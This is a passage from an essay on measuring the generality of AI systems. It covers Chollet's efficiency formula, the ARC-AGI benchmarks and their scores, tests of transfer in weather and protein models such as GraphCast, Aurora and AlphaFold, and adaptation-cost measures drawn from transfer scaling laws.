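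Suppose, for illustration, that the built-in geometry accounts for a fifth of the solution and the network needs ten exposures to each remaining piece of information to learn it. Then P is 0.2 and E is 8, so the ratio can't exceed 0.8 / 8.2, or about 0.1.

The true figure could be lower still. The shortest program that reproduces tens of thousands of known structures may well contain the physical rules behind them, and those rules would also predict new structures. GD would then be close to zero, and any learner would score close to zero on the task, however efficiently it learned. This is a strange result for a measure of learning efficiency, and it follows from Chollet's decision to give no credit for tasks whose training data already determine the answer.

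GraphCast has the same problem on a larger scale. It trained on 39 years of ERA5 data, or about 57,000 states of the atmosphere at six-hour intervals. ECMWF produces ERA5 by combining observations with a physics-based forecasting model, so GraphCast's training data already reflected meteorologists' knowledge of physics. GraphCast's developers also gave it a map of land and sea and the amount of sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere. As a frozen network, it scores zero or has no score, like AlphaFold 2.

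### Prices and scopes

Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because all three quantities depend on Kolmogorov complexity and on the shortest solution to the task, which nobody knows for proteins or weather. Like Υ, the formula ignores computing time, though Chollet suggests that others could add terms for time, energy and risk.

He also concedes that measuring prior knowledge in full would generally be impractical. He therefore recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, on tasks they can all learn, at a level of skill they can all reach. These conditions rule out most of the comparisons that matter here. AlphaFold 2's pipeline and GraphCast's share no tasks, so the measure can't rank them. No unaided person can reach AlphaFold 2's accuracy, so the measure can't compare it with people at that level. GraphCast and Aurora could be compared on weather, but Aurora's pretraining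 would make their priors very different.

Chollet's formula measures efficiency, and a system's breadth affects its score only through the choice of scope. Chollet defines a system's own scope as the valued tasks it can learn. If a tester averages over that scope, being unable to learn chess doesn't lower the score of AlphaFold 2's pipeline. If a tester averages over a hundred equally valued tasks and the pipeline can learn only one of them, its score falls to a hundredth of what it earns on that task.

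Chollet writes that a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary", and he rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to do without one. He considers human intelligence itself specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a few cities, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. Similarly, the human body can swim and climb mountains but would not survive on most other planets. If people are specialists too, calling AlphaFold 2 narrow means that it covers little of the range of tasks people can do.

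### ARC-AGI, the working substitute

Since the formula can't be computed, Chollet published a test along with it, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second in each pair. The rule may be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to extend a line until it bounces off an obstacle. The test-taker gets a new first grid and must produce the second exactly, within three attempts. Of the 1,000 tasks, 200 are private so that developers can't build the answers into their systems.

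The tasks are meant to require only "Core Knowledge", a set of assumptions about objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry that some developmental psychologists believe people are born with. Chollet reported that every task was solved by at least one of three people with high IQs. He also listed the test's weaknesses: he had not measured the generalisation difficulty of the tasks, nobody had shown that a high score predicts anything else, and the true list of innate human knowledge is uncertain.

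ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the format but has harder puzzles, all of which people can solve without training. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, also holds a yearly competition for open-source systems that run without internet access. ARC Prize reports that the best entry of 2025 solved 24% of the private tasks, at 20 cents per task. The leading teams had used large amounts of data to raise their systems' skill, training them on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles.

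Both versions are now close to solved. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on the first and 90.4% on the second. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks in this year's competition, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, is interactive, a format Chollet suggested in 2019 as a more direct test of his definition. An agent enters an unfamiliar turn-based game with no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal (Chollet, 2026). It sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs on each level with the number people needed. A score of 100% means the agent finished every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

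According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. The data come from about 500 members of the public, whom the foundation did not select for skill at puzzles. Participants earned $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed.

AI systems scored below 1% at the launch in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September at a cost of about $26,000. These figures are for the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game. It lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize also reports scores with a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long histories. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% for about $19,000. The table adds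 the newer results Faisal reports.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the higher score to the software. This overstates the role of the adapter, which contains no knowledge of the games and mainly stops the model from losing its reasoning. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6.

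Other harnesses contribute more. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games, compared with 13% in the standard test. The model's weights were the same, but the harness's developers had told it how to investigate, and in Chollet's terms those instructions are a prior.

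### What a perfect score leaves out

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI systems even after the systems could finish the games. This result is direct evidence that a current model can acquire a new skill from little experience, and by Chollet's 2019 grades it looks like at least broad generalisation.

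The number of actions corresponds roughly to E in the formula, but the test does not adjust for P. GPT-6 Astra could draw on everything it had learned about language, programming and mathematics, and it used this knowledge to invent a compact algebraic notation for keeping track of each game. In 2019 Chollet wrote that AI systems with more extensive priors than his test assumes should not take it, a condition that no large language model meets. People also bring acquired knowledge, including experience with video games, but much less of it.

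A score of 100% shows that a model learns these games efficiently given what it already knows, but not that it would score higher than a person on the whole ratio, if someone could calculate it. ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. According to Faisal, the foundation plans a fourth version, about creating new ideas, for early 2027.

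### Small networks built for the puzzles

AlphaFold 2 would score zero on ARC-AGI because it can't take a coloured grid as input, but some other specialist systems do much better. In 2025 ARC Prize gave its top award for papers to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More*, which introduced the Tiny Recursive Model. This network has about seven million parameters, a fifth as many as GraphCast, and improves its answer to a puzzle by repeatedly revising it. It solves about 45% of ARC-AGI-1, more than many large language models could at the time, but it can't hold a conversation or write a program.

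Training such a network can cost very little. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. The transformer matched the Tiny Recursive Model on ARC-AGI-1. It learned only from the puzzles, including the solved examples that come with each test puzzle. It scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2, but Faisal reports that a network of 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, has since scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, which suggests that such networks are not limited to easy puzzles.

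Some systems for these puzzles don't use a neural network. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, which searches for short programs that explain the examples and uses hand-written pattern detectors to guide the search. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.000035 per task. Its detectors encode Core Knowledge, so it resembles the kind of solver Chollet recommended building.

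These systems pose a problem for ARC-AGI as a test of generality. Chollet had predicted, in a passage he called highly speculative, that a program with human-level results on ARC would have a scope close to that of human thought. The small networks are not at that level, but they solve many of the puzzles and can do almost nothing else. Chen's winning system is better evidence against the prediction, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes competition entries in general as purpose-built for the contest. Vakde gives a likely reason for the small networks' success, which is that the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles are new but use only concepts that also appear in the training puzzles.

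Chollet's formula handles these cases better than the ARC-AGI test does. Vakde's training procedure starts with few priors and uses only about a thousand puzzles, so it may convert information into skill more efficiently than a language model trained on much of the internet. It could fairly count as the more intelligent of the two over a scope containing only grid puzzles, but its average would fall sharply if the scope also included translation and chess. An ARC-AGI score can't show this difference because the test contains only grid puzzles.

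An observer told the company Poetiq that its ARC puzzle solver might not transfer to real applications, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. The solver guides a language model to write and correct code for each puzzle. Poetiq replied that the solver is specialised but the larger system behind it is meant for general use. Testing that claim would require giving the larger system tasks other than ARC puzzles.

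## Transfer to unseen cases and tasks without retraining

Zero-shot transfer is a system's performance on cases or tasks outside its training, with its weights unchanged. A frozen system such as AlphaFold 2 can't learn anything new, but it may still succeed at such cases or tasks. A system that transfers well has learned something more general than its examples, so transfer is a natural candidate for a measure of generality.

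### Three grades of transfer

Transfer can be graded by how far the test is from the training data:

- New cases come from the same distribution as the training data, such as next year's ordinary weather.
- Out-of-range cases are of a familiar kind but more extreme than anything in training, such as a storm stronger than any on record.
- New tasks use the same input and output format for another purpose, such as asking a forecasting model how the atmosphere would respond to an artificial source of heat.

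Handling new cases of a known task is roughly what Chollet calls local generalisation. AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast both do this well, AlphaFold 2 on proteins and GraphCast on weather more recent than their training data. Tests of the harder grades of generalisation are more informative.

To calculate a score, a tester can run the frozen system on several groups of held-out cases or tasks and report either the average or the worst result. A storm-warning service, for example, would care more about the worst result. If a system scores 90 on four groups and 10 on the fifth, its average is 74 and its worst result is 10.

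Calculating either number requires a record of the training data. If a system solves 70 of 100 test problems, but 40 of the 100 were in its training data and it solved all of those, then it solved only 30 of the 60 new ones.

Such overlap can be hard to detect. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) studied models such as AlphaFold 3, which predict the structure of a protein together with a small molecule bound to it. On 2,600 structures released after the models' training cut-off, accuracy fell steadily as the structures became less similar to their nearest match in the training data. Developers often count a protein as new if it shares less than 40% of its sequence with any training protein, but many proteins below that limit had a pocket similar to one in the training data, with a similar molecule bound in the same position.

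Boltz-2, a newer model, had two more years of training data. The extra data made more of the test cases familiar but did not seem to help with the unfamiliar ones. IsoDDE may do better on these, since it beat AlphaFold 3 on a benchmark that Isomorphic Labs describes as a test of generalisation.

### Removing the strongest cyclones

With weather models, researchers can create out-of-range cases by deleting part of the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, an early AI weather model that is cheap to train. They prepared five versions of the data for 1979 to 2015:

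- the full set
- a set without any moment when the pressure at sea level fell below 988 hectopascals somewhere in the tropics, which removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5
- a set of the same reduced size that kept the strong cyclones and lost other moments at random
- a set without strong cyclones in the western Pacific
- a set without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic

They trained five networks on each set, starting from different random weights, and tested all 25 on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5. (Lower pressure means a stronger storm.)

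The networks trained without strong cyclones failed to forecast them. The storms they predicted stopped strengthening near the maximum intensity in the training data, and the typical forecast barely went below 980 hectopascals. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in training, the networks predicted that it would weaken. The networks trained on the randomly reduced set did about as well as those trained on the full set, so the smaller amount of data didn't cause the failure.

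All of these networks were about equally good at forecasting ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones. An average score over global weather would therefore not have shown the failure at all.

Removing strong cyclones in just one ocean from the training data harmed the forecasts much less. The networks still forecast that every tested storm there would strengthen, often to well below 970 hectopascals. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, they did about as well as networks trained on the full data. They must have used what they had learned about cyclones in other oceans. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help in the same way, although their pressures can be just as low. These storms get their energy from temperature contrasts, while tropical cyclones get it from the heat released when water vapour condenses.

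### Record rain in Dubai

The same group has since tested GraphCast on a real storm, which dropped 60 mm of rain in 12 hours on the area around Dubai in April 2024. The local maximum in the training data was 33 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) report in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* that GraphCast predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead.

They distinguish extrapolation, in which a model works out an extreme event from weaker ones in the same place, from translocation, in which it draws on equally strong events of the same kind elsewhere. To find out which GraphCast had used, they capped the rainfall in similar storms outside Dubai at 30 mm and trained the model further on the altered data. The new version still predicted the winds and pressures correctly, but its rainfall forecast for Dubai dropped to just over 30 mm. They conclude that GraphCast had relied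 on translocation.

The rainfall-cap experiment is weaker evidence than the cyclone experiment because capping the storms' rainfall gives the model false information instead of just withholding information. Even a model that could extrapolate might have learned the cap. But a separate result supports the conclusion. In five storms that produced 90 to 100 mm, GraphCast predicted only 30 to 60 mm, although its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. A model that underestimates extremes like those in its training data is unlikely to extrapolate well to unseen ones.

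The Dubai storm also shows that the grades depend on how one describes a case. The storm was out of range for Dubai but well within range for the northern hemisphere.

### Are AI models worse at records?

An earlier study by Zhang and colleagues reported that GraphCast and two other AI models underestimated record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and that the errors grew with the margin of the record. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) argues that this doesn't prove a failure to extrapolate, because GraphCast produces a single forecast and is trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If a day is equally likely to reach 38 or 42 degrees, the best such forecast is 40. A tester who looks only at the days that broke a record of 41 will always find the forecast two degrees too low, even though nobody could have made a better one.

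They therefore tested four AI models that produce many alternative forecasts, including WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's physics-based equivalent. The AI models did better on record heat and cold at almost every margin and lead time, but their advantage for wind shrank as the records became more extreme. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that between 39% and 45% of heat records in 2022 exceeded every physics-based forecast, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based figure to between 9% and 16%, although the corrected forecasts still had worse overall scores for extremes.

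Wessel and colleagues count any value above the local maximum for 1979 to 2017 as a record, but the version of WeatherNext 2 that Van Velthoven and colleagues tested had trained on data up to 2021. If Wessel and colleagues used the same version, its training data may already have included values as high as some of their records. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoid this problem by defining records against the maximum for 1979 to 2021.

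Neither study contradicts the cyclone experiment, because both use local records. A record temperature in London is ordinary in many other places, so a model could predict it by translocation. For tropical cyclones, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that the best AI model located 90% of the 2025 storms scored more accurately than ECMWF's physics-based forecasts did, but still underestimated peak winds.

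AI models may be able to produce storms beyond the historical record, but the storms aren't necessarily accurate. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona that would make a weather model turn it into something like Hurricane Sandy. The resulting storm's pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. No such storm has occurred, so there is no observation to compare it with.

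### Artificial disturbances

A forecasting model can also be used for physics experiments, which is a new task in the same format. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tried this with Pangu-Weather. They started from the average atmosphere for a season, which is smoother than any real day in the training data. They then subtracted the change that the model would normally make to this average state, so that the atmosphere stayed still until they disturbed it:

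x(t + 1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

Here x is the state of the atmosphere, N is the model, x̄ is the average state and f is an optional push, such as added heat. If x starts at x̄ and f is zero, x never changes.

Hakim and Masanam expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the training prevents this. Instead, the effects spread in physically plausible ways in all four experiments:

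- Weak, steady heating in the tropics produced the pattern of winds known from theory, and waves that spread to higher latitudes over 20 days.
- A disturbance over the North Pacific grew into realistic storms with fronts.
- When only the pressure pattern at one level was disturbed, the air began to move towards the low. Over about six hours it turned until it blew around the low, as the Earth's rotation requires.
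- A weak low in the tropical Atlantic grew into a hurricane only if its pressure was at least about 5 hectopascals below normal. With all the water vapour removed, even a strong one died out.

These results are good evidence that the model learned more than a list of past weather patterns. But Hakim and Masanam chose the experiments themselves and judged the results mostly by whether they looked right, without running a physics-based model for comparison.

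Pangu-Weather also lacks the butterfly effect, an important property of the real atmosphere in which tiny differences in starting conditions grow very fast. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that these differences grow far too slowly in the version that forecasts 24 hours at a time. The version with one-hour steps behaves more realistically, but its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version. A tester who scores physical realism could therefore rank the two versions in the opposite order from one who scores accuracy.

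Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026) compared four models, including GraphCast and Aurora, in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*. They let the models run freely for 30 days, until the forecasts no longer matched the real weather. For the next 30 days, they replaced one kind of variable, such as temperature, with its true values every six hours. In a physically consistent model, this should also correct other variables, such as wind. By their measure, the effect on the other variables was 46.2% for Aurora and 20.5% for GraphCast, the lowest of the four. GraphCast became unstable when they inserted temperatures at all 37 levels, so they left out the top 11.

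Aurora also handles noisy starting conditions better than GraphCast. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026), random noise severely disrupted GraphCast's forecasts, while Aurora gradually removed the noise and went on to produce realistic weather. But the same pull towards familiar states that corrects noise can also erase real changes. According to *WIND* (2026), AI weather models that start in a warmer climate tend to drift back to the climate of their training data. Similarly, FourCastNet weakened storms that were stronger than any in its training data.

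### Proteins with two shapes

Most proteins have one stable shape, but fold-switching proteins change between two. AlphaFold 2 was trained to predict one correct structure, so finding both shapes is close to a new task in the same format. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues tested it on 92 fold-switching proteins in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (2024). Both shapes of each protein were probably in the training data. With standard settings for single chains, AlphaFold 2 found both shapes for 11 proteins and AlphaFold 3 for 7. Combining several methods and more than 280,000 predictions raised the total to 32, or 35%.

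They then tried seven fold-switching proteins from outside the training data and got both shapes for only one. This sample is too small to show a difference by itself, since an unchanged success rate of 35% would produce one success or none nearly a quarter of the time. Other evidence strengthens the case for memorisation. AlphaFold 2 sometimes predicted a shape from its training data even when the related sequences it received pointed to the other one. Schafer and Porter (2024), in *AlphaFold2’s training set powers its predictions of fold-switched conformations*, used an approach closer to the cyclone experiment, testing a version of the network trained on fewer structures, and also attribute AlphaFold 2's successes to its training set.

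AlphaFold 2's own reliability estimates did not reveal the problem. With the most successful method, about 30% of all predictions matched neither of the protein's known shapes. Among the predictions that AlphaFold 2 rated most reliable, the share was nearly 70%.

### Altered binding sites

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, gave four co-folding models proteins that should no longer bind their usual molecule. They began with an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. In one test, they replaced every amino acid touching the ATP with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed most of the forces that hold ATP in place. All four models still put the ATP in the same position. In another test, they filled the pocket with bulky amino acids that left no room for the ATP. Two models still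 placed it entirely inside the pocket, and some predictions had overlapping atoms.

When the tests were repeated with AlphaFold 3 on 285 protein complexes, the model still placed the molecule in its original position after the protein was altered in more than half of the complexes it had originally predicted correctly. Nobody measured the altered proteins in a laboratory, so the expected results come from chemical reasoning. That reasoning is most convincing when the pocket is full, because two atoms can't occupy the same space.

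This test can't be run on AlphaFold 2, which doesn't accept small molecules as input. The results are evidence about its successor, AlphaFold 3, and suggest that a model can predict familiar cases very accurately without having learned the physics.

### Predicting the effects of mutations

Protein language models provide a more successful example of a new task. They learn to predict missing amino acids in natural sequences, without any information about which mutations are harmful. Researchers can still use them to score a mutation:

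score = log p(new amino acid) − log p(original amino acid)

where p is the probability that the model gives each amino acid at that position. If the original has a probability of 0.4 and the replacement 0.004, the score is −2 with logarithms to base 10, which suggests that the mutation is harmful. Such scores tend to agree with laboratory measurements, though far from perfectly. The method works because evolution tends to remove harmful mutations, so they are rare in the sequences that the models learn from.

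However, the model produces the same probabilities as before, and a researcher has found another use for them. This raises the question of whether the task is new for the model or only for the researcher. The same question arises each time a biologist finds another use for AlphaFold 2's structures.

### Depth within a domain

A model can transfer well to new cases in its own field but be unable to process tasks in other formats. Pangu-Weather produces sensible results for disturbances unlike anything in its training data, but it can't take a protein sequence as input. Its transfer score therefore depends on whether the held-out tasks include ones it can't process. If it averages 80 on ten weather tasks and the tester adds 990 tasks in other formats, each scored zero, its average falls to 0.8.

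If the tester includes only tasks in a format the system accepts, the score measures how deeply the system has learned its field, which is different from generality. As Van Velthoven and colleagues point out, the equations in a conventional physics-based weather model apply in the same way when conditions exceed a historical record. Such a model might well transfer better than GraphCast to a warmer climate or an unprecedented cyclone, but it is just as narrow because it only forecasts the weather.

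The tester could include the other 990 tasks and accept the low score, on the grounds that "narrow" means failing outside the format. AlphaFold 2, GraphCast and Aurora would then all be classified as narrow, as expected. But the number of tasks a system can't accept would determine nearly all of its score. The score would again measure breadth of coverage and depend on the same choice of tasks and weights, and the experiments on cyclones and fold-switching proteins would hardly affect it.

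Transfer is more useful for comparing systems that share a format. On current evidence, Aurora has learned atmospheric physics more deeply than GraphCast, although nobody seems to have repeated the cyclone-removal experiment with either. The measure can't rank a weather model against AlphaFold 2 because they have no held-out tasks in common.

It also favours systems with a flexible format. Claude Fable 5.2 accepts text, which can describe a chess position, a legal question or an amino-acid sequence, so "new tasks in the same format" covers much of what people mean by generality. But a tester has to know which of those tasks were in the model's training, and Tu had to infer from test results that Claude had learned from protein sequences. GraphCast, by contrast, was trained on a public dataset with known dates.

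## Adaptation cost and the reuse of pretrained specialists

A frozen AlphaFold 2 can do only what its weights already allow, but developers usually adapt a good network to new tasks. Adaptation cost is the data, compute or added information needed to bring a pretrained model to a set level of performance on a new task. A model with a low adaptation cost on many tasks has a latent generality that its zero-shot scores don't measure.

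To define this exactly, let C(M, t) be the smallest budget with which developers can bring model M to the passing score on task t. The latent generality of M at budget B is then

G(M, B) = Σ wₜ · [C(M, t) ≤ B], summed over all tasks t on the list

This measure adds a budget to the earlier measure of breadth but keeps the same weights and bracket, so it still requires a list of tasks.

### How the budget changes the result

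Suppose model P needs no new examples to pass one task, 50 to pass a second and 5,000 to pass a third, while model Q needs 100 for each.

| Budget in examples | Tasks P passes | Tasks Q passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 2 | 3 |
| 5,000 | 3 | 3 |

P is more general at the two smaller budgets, Q is more general at 100, and they tie at 5,000. With a budget of zero, G is a zero-shot score. With no limit, developers can overwrite every weight, so any large network with suitable inputs and outputs would pass nearly every task that such networks can learn. AlphaFold 2, GraphCast and Aurora would then tie with one another and with a network with random weights.

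What the budget counts also matters. If it counts only examples, AlphaFold 2 can forecast the weather without using any of the budget, because someone can attach GraphCast to it without collecting new data. A budget that counts added bits rules this out, since GraphCast's parameters take up about 1.2 billion bits. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can add fewer bits by leaving a network's weights as they are and training a small correction to them. For a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, the correction might be the product of two thin grids with 16,000 numbers between them, instead of a million new weights.

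### The untrained copy as a baseline

To measure how much pretraining helped, a tester has to compare the pretrained model with an untrained copy of the same network. If both reach the passing score after 500 examples, the task was easy and pretraining contributed nothing. If the pretrained model needs 500 and the copy needs 50,000, pretraining saved 99% of the data. Without this baseline, the tester would credit the pretrained weights with whatever the architecture and the new data could have achieved without them.

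The two learning curves, which plot error against the number of examples, can also cross. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, therefore fix the target instead of the amount of data. Their measure is

n(ε) = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε

where L(n) is the expected error after n examples and ε is the target. They tried it on handwritten digits, giving a small classifier three kinds of input: the raw pixels, the output of a network pretrained on photographs, and a compressed code from a network that had learned to reproduce digits.

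| Input to the classifier | Error after 60 examples | Error after 31,936 examples | Examples needed for an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network pretrained on photographs | 0.88 | 0.05 | 3,395 |
| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 31,936 |
| Compressed code for digits | 0.70 | 0.13 | more than 31,936 |

The compressed code is best with 60 examples and worst with 31,936. Pretraining on photographs reduces the data needed to about a ninth of what raw pixels require. No input reaches the target with 60 examples, so ranking them at that point would be premature.

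### Effective data transferred

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) express the benefit of pretraining as an amount of data. They trained transformers of many sizes on Python code, some from scratch and some after pretraining on English text. For each pretrained model, they calculated the effective data transferred, D_T, which is how much additional Python a from-scratch model of the same size would have needed to do equally well. For a pretrained model with 40 million parameters, trained on 300,000 characters of Python, D_T was about 1,000 times that amount.

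When Python was scarce, the results fitted the formula

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

where D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters and N is the number of parameters. For transfer from English to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. Doubling the fine-tuning data therefore raises D_T by only 13%, while a model ten times as large gets 2.4 times as much from its pretraining.

Hernandez and colleagues believe these exponents measure the generality of a model and how close two kinds of data are. When they replaced half of the English with other programming languages, β stayed at 0.38, so they suggest that β depends on the architecture and the target, not on the pretraining data. However, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096. By the formula, the mixed pretraining is worth about 3.8 times as much as English alone at 300,000 characters of Python. This is a good measure of how well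 one kind of pretraining suits one target. Measuring generality would require the same experiment on many targets, and Hernandez and colleagues tried only Python.

Hernandez and colleagues also found that pretraining can hurt performance. Small pretrained models never caught up with small models trained from scratch, even with 10 or 100 times as much data as should have been enough. They call this ossification, though they add that better tuning might have fixed it. A tester who looked only at the pretrained models would have seen them improve with more data and missed the harm.

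*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) adds a term for what pretraining can never supply. Its formula for the error of a fine-tuned model is

L = (A · p^(−α) + G) · f^(−β) + E

where p is the amount of pretraining data, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, E is the error that no model can avoid, and A, α and β are constants fitted separately from those above. G is the transfer gap. As pretraining grows without limit, the term A · p^(−α) vanishes and G remains, so the fine-tuning data needed to reach a target error θ approaches

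f = (G / (θ − E))^(1/β)

If β were 0.5, halving the gap would cut the data needed to a quarter. A model with small gaps to many different tasks would be general in a way that more pretraining on the same kind of data can't replicate.

### Counting the cost in bits

Description length combines the final accuracy and the effort of reaching it in one number. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice has a list of inputs with their labels, while Bob has only the inputs. Alice sends the labels in blocks. After each block, both train the same small classifier, or probe, on everything sent so far, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. The total length is

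L = t₁ · log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct labels of the next block after i blocks. With 48 possible labels, each label in the first block costs about 5.6 bits. Once the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, a label costs only 0.07 bits. A pretrained model whose output makes the task easy to learn gets the cost down early.

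Accuracy can miss this difference. Voita and Titov trained a probe on the word-level layer of the language model ELMo. It labelled real parts of speech with 93.7% accuracy and random tags, one for each word, with 96.3%. The probe had memorised the random tags, which was visible in the description length: 302,000 bits for the random tags and 173,000 for the real ones.

One drawback is that the total usually keeps growing with the size of the dataset. Whitney and colleagues avoid this by counting only the error above the target ε, Σ max(0, L(n) − ε). This sum stops growing once the learner reaches ε. For the handwritten digits, the sum is about 380 bits with the network pretrained on photographs and about 2,650 bits with raw pixels.

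### Aurora's four adaptations

Aurora is the best documented case among the specialist systems. Bodnar and colleagues reported in Nature in 2025 that pretraining took about two and a half weeks on 32 graphics processors. Each adaptation then took a small team four to eight weeks, whereas a conventional model usually takes several years to develop. The table gives the share of targets on which the adapted versions matched or outperformed existing systems.

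| Task | Compared with | Forecast length | Share of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution | Europe's atmospheric chemistry service, CAMS | 5 days | 74% |
| Ocean waves | ECMWF's wave model | 10 days | 86% |
| Cyclone tracks | Seven forecasting centres | 5 days | 100% |
| Weather on a 0.1-degree grid | ECMWF's physics-based model | 10 days | 92% |

Aurora passes all four tasks if the passing level is parity on 70% of targets, and two if it is 90%. Adapting it took modest computing and engineering time but a lot of data. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry* (2026) describes the pollution version, which had CAMS analyses from October 2017 to May 2022 and a coarser CAMS record going back to 2003. The team continued training the pretrained weights on short forecasts, then used LoRA to improve the longer ones. The resulting model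 can produce a five-day global forecast in under a minute. Bodnar and colleagues acknowledge that such quick development depends on data from decades of conventional modelling.

The success rates compare Aurora with other forecasting systems, so they show that the adapted versions are useful but not how much pretraining contributed. Measuring that would require training a copy of Aurora from scratch on the same pollution data. Nearly five years of detailed global data, plus the older record, could teach a large network a good deal even without pretraining.

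It is also unclear how new the pollution task was to the network. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability* lists CAMS chemistry data among the pretraining sources, and *FlowDA* (2026) names a CAMS record of past conditions. Such records contain wind and temperature as well as gases, so we can't tell from these descriptions whether the network had seen pollutant levels before fine-tuning. If it had, the adaptation was closer to refinement than to learning a new task.

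### Four tasks in one domain

The four tasks are similar because they all involve predicting how quantities on a map of the Earth change over the next few days. Wind carries pollutants and raises waves, a cyclone's track can be found by following the low pressure at its centre in a weather forecast, and forecasting weather on a finer grid is the same problem in more detail. Pollution and waves are the stronger evidence of breadth because they involve chemistry, emissions and the behaviour of water. *FlowDA* adapts Aurora to a somewhat different task, data assimilation, which estimates the present state of the atmosphere from incomplete observations. It does this both with LoRA and by retraining all the weights.

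On this evidence, Aurora covers one wide domain. A tester could use adaptation cost to find where that domain ends without first deciding what counts as a different task. The tester would adapt Aurora and an untrained copy to tasks increasingly far from weather, such as ocean currents, the spread of wildfires, medical scans and protein structures, and plot how much data the pretraining saves on each. If the saving is a factor of 100 for waves and disappears for medical scans, the domain ends somewhere between the two. If the saving persists for medical scans, Aurora has learned something general about images or grids, which would be much better evidence of generality than success on a sixth forecasting task.

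The experiment on rainfall in Dubai showed that GraphCast can also be trained further. But its set of variables is fixed, so a pollution version would need new input and output layers. Aurora's more flexible encoder should make this kind of change easier, which is the best reason to call it more general than GraphCast on this measure. This ranking is still a guess until someone adapts both models to the same new task with the same data.

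### Proteins with 24 measurements

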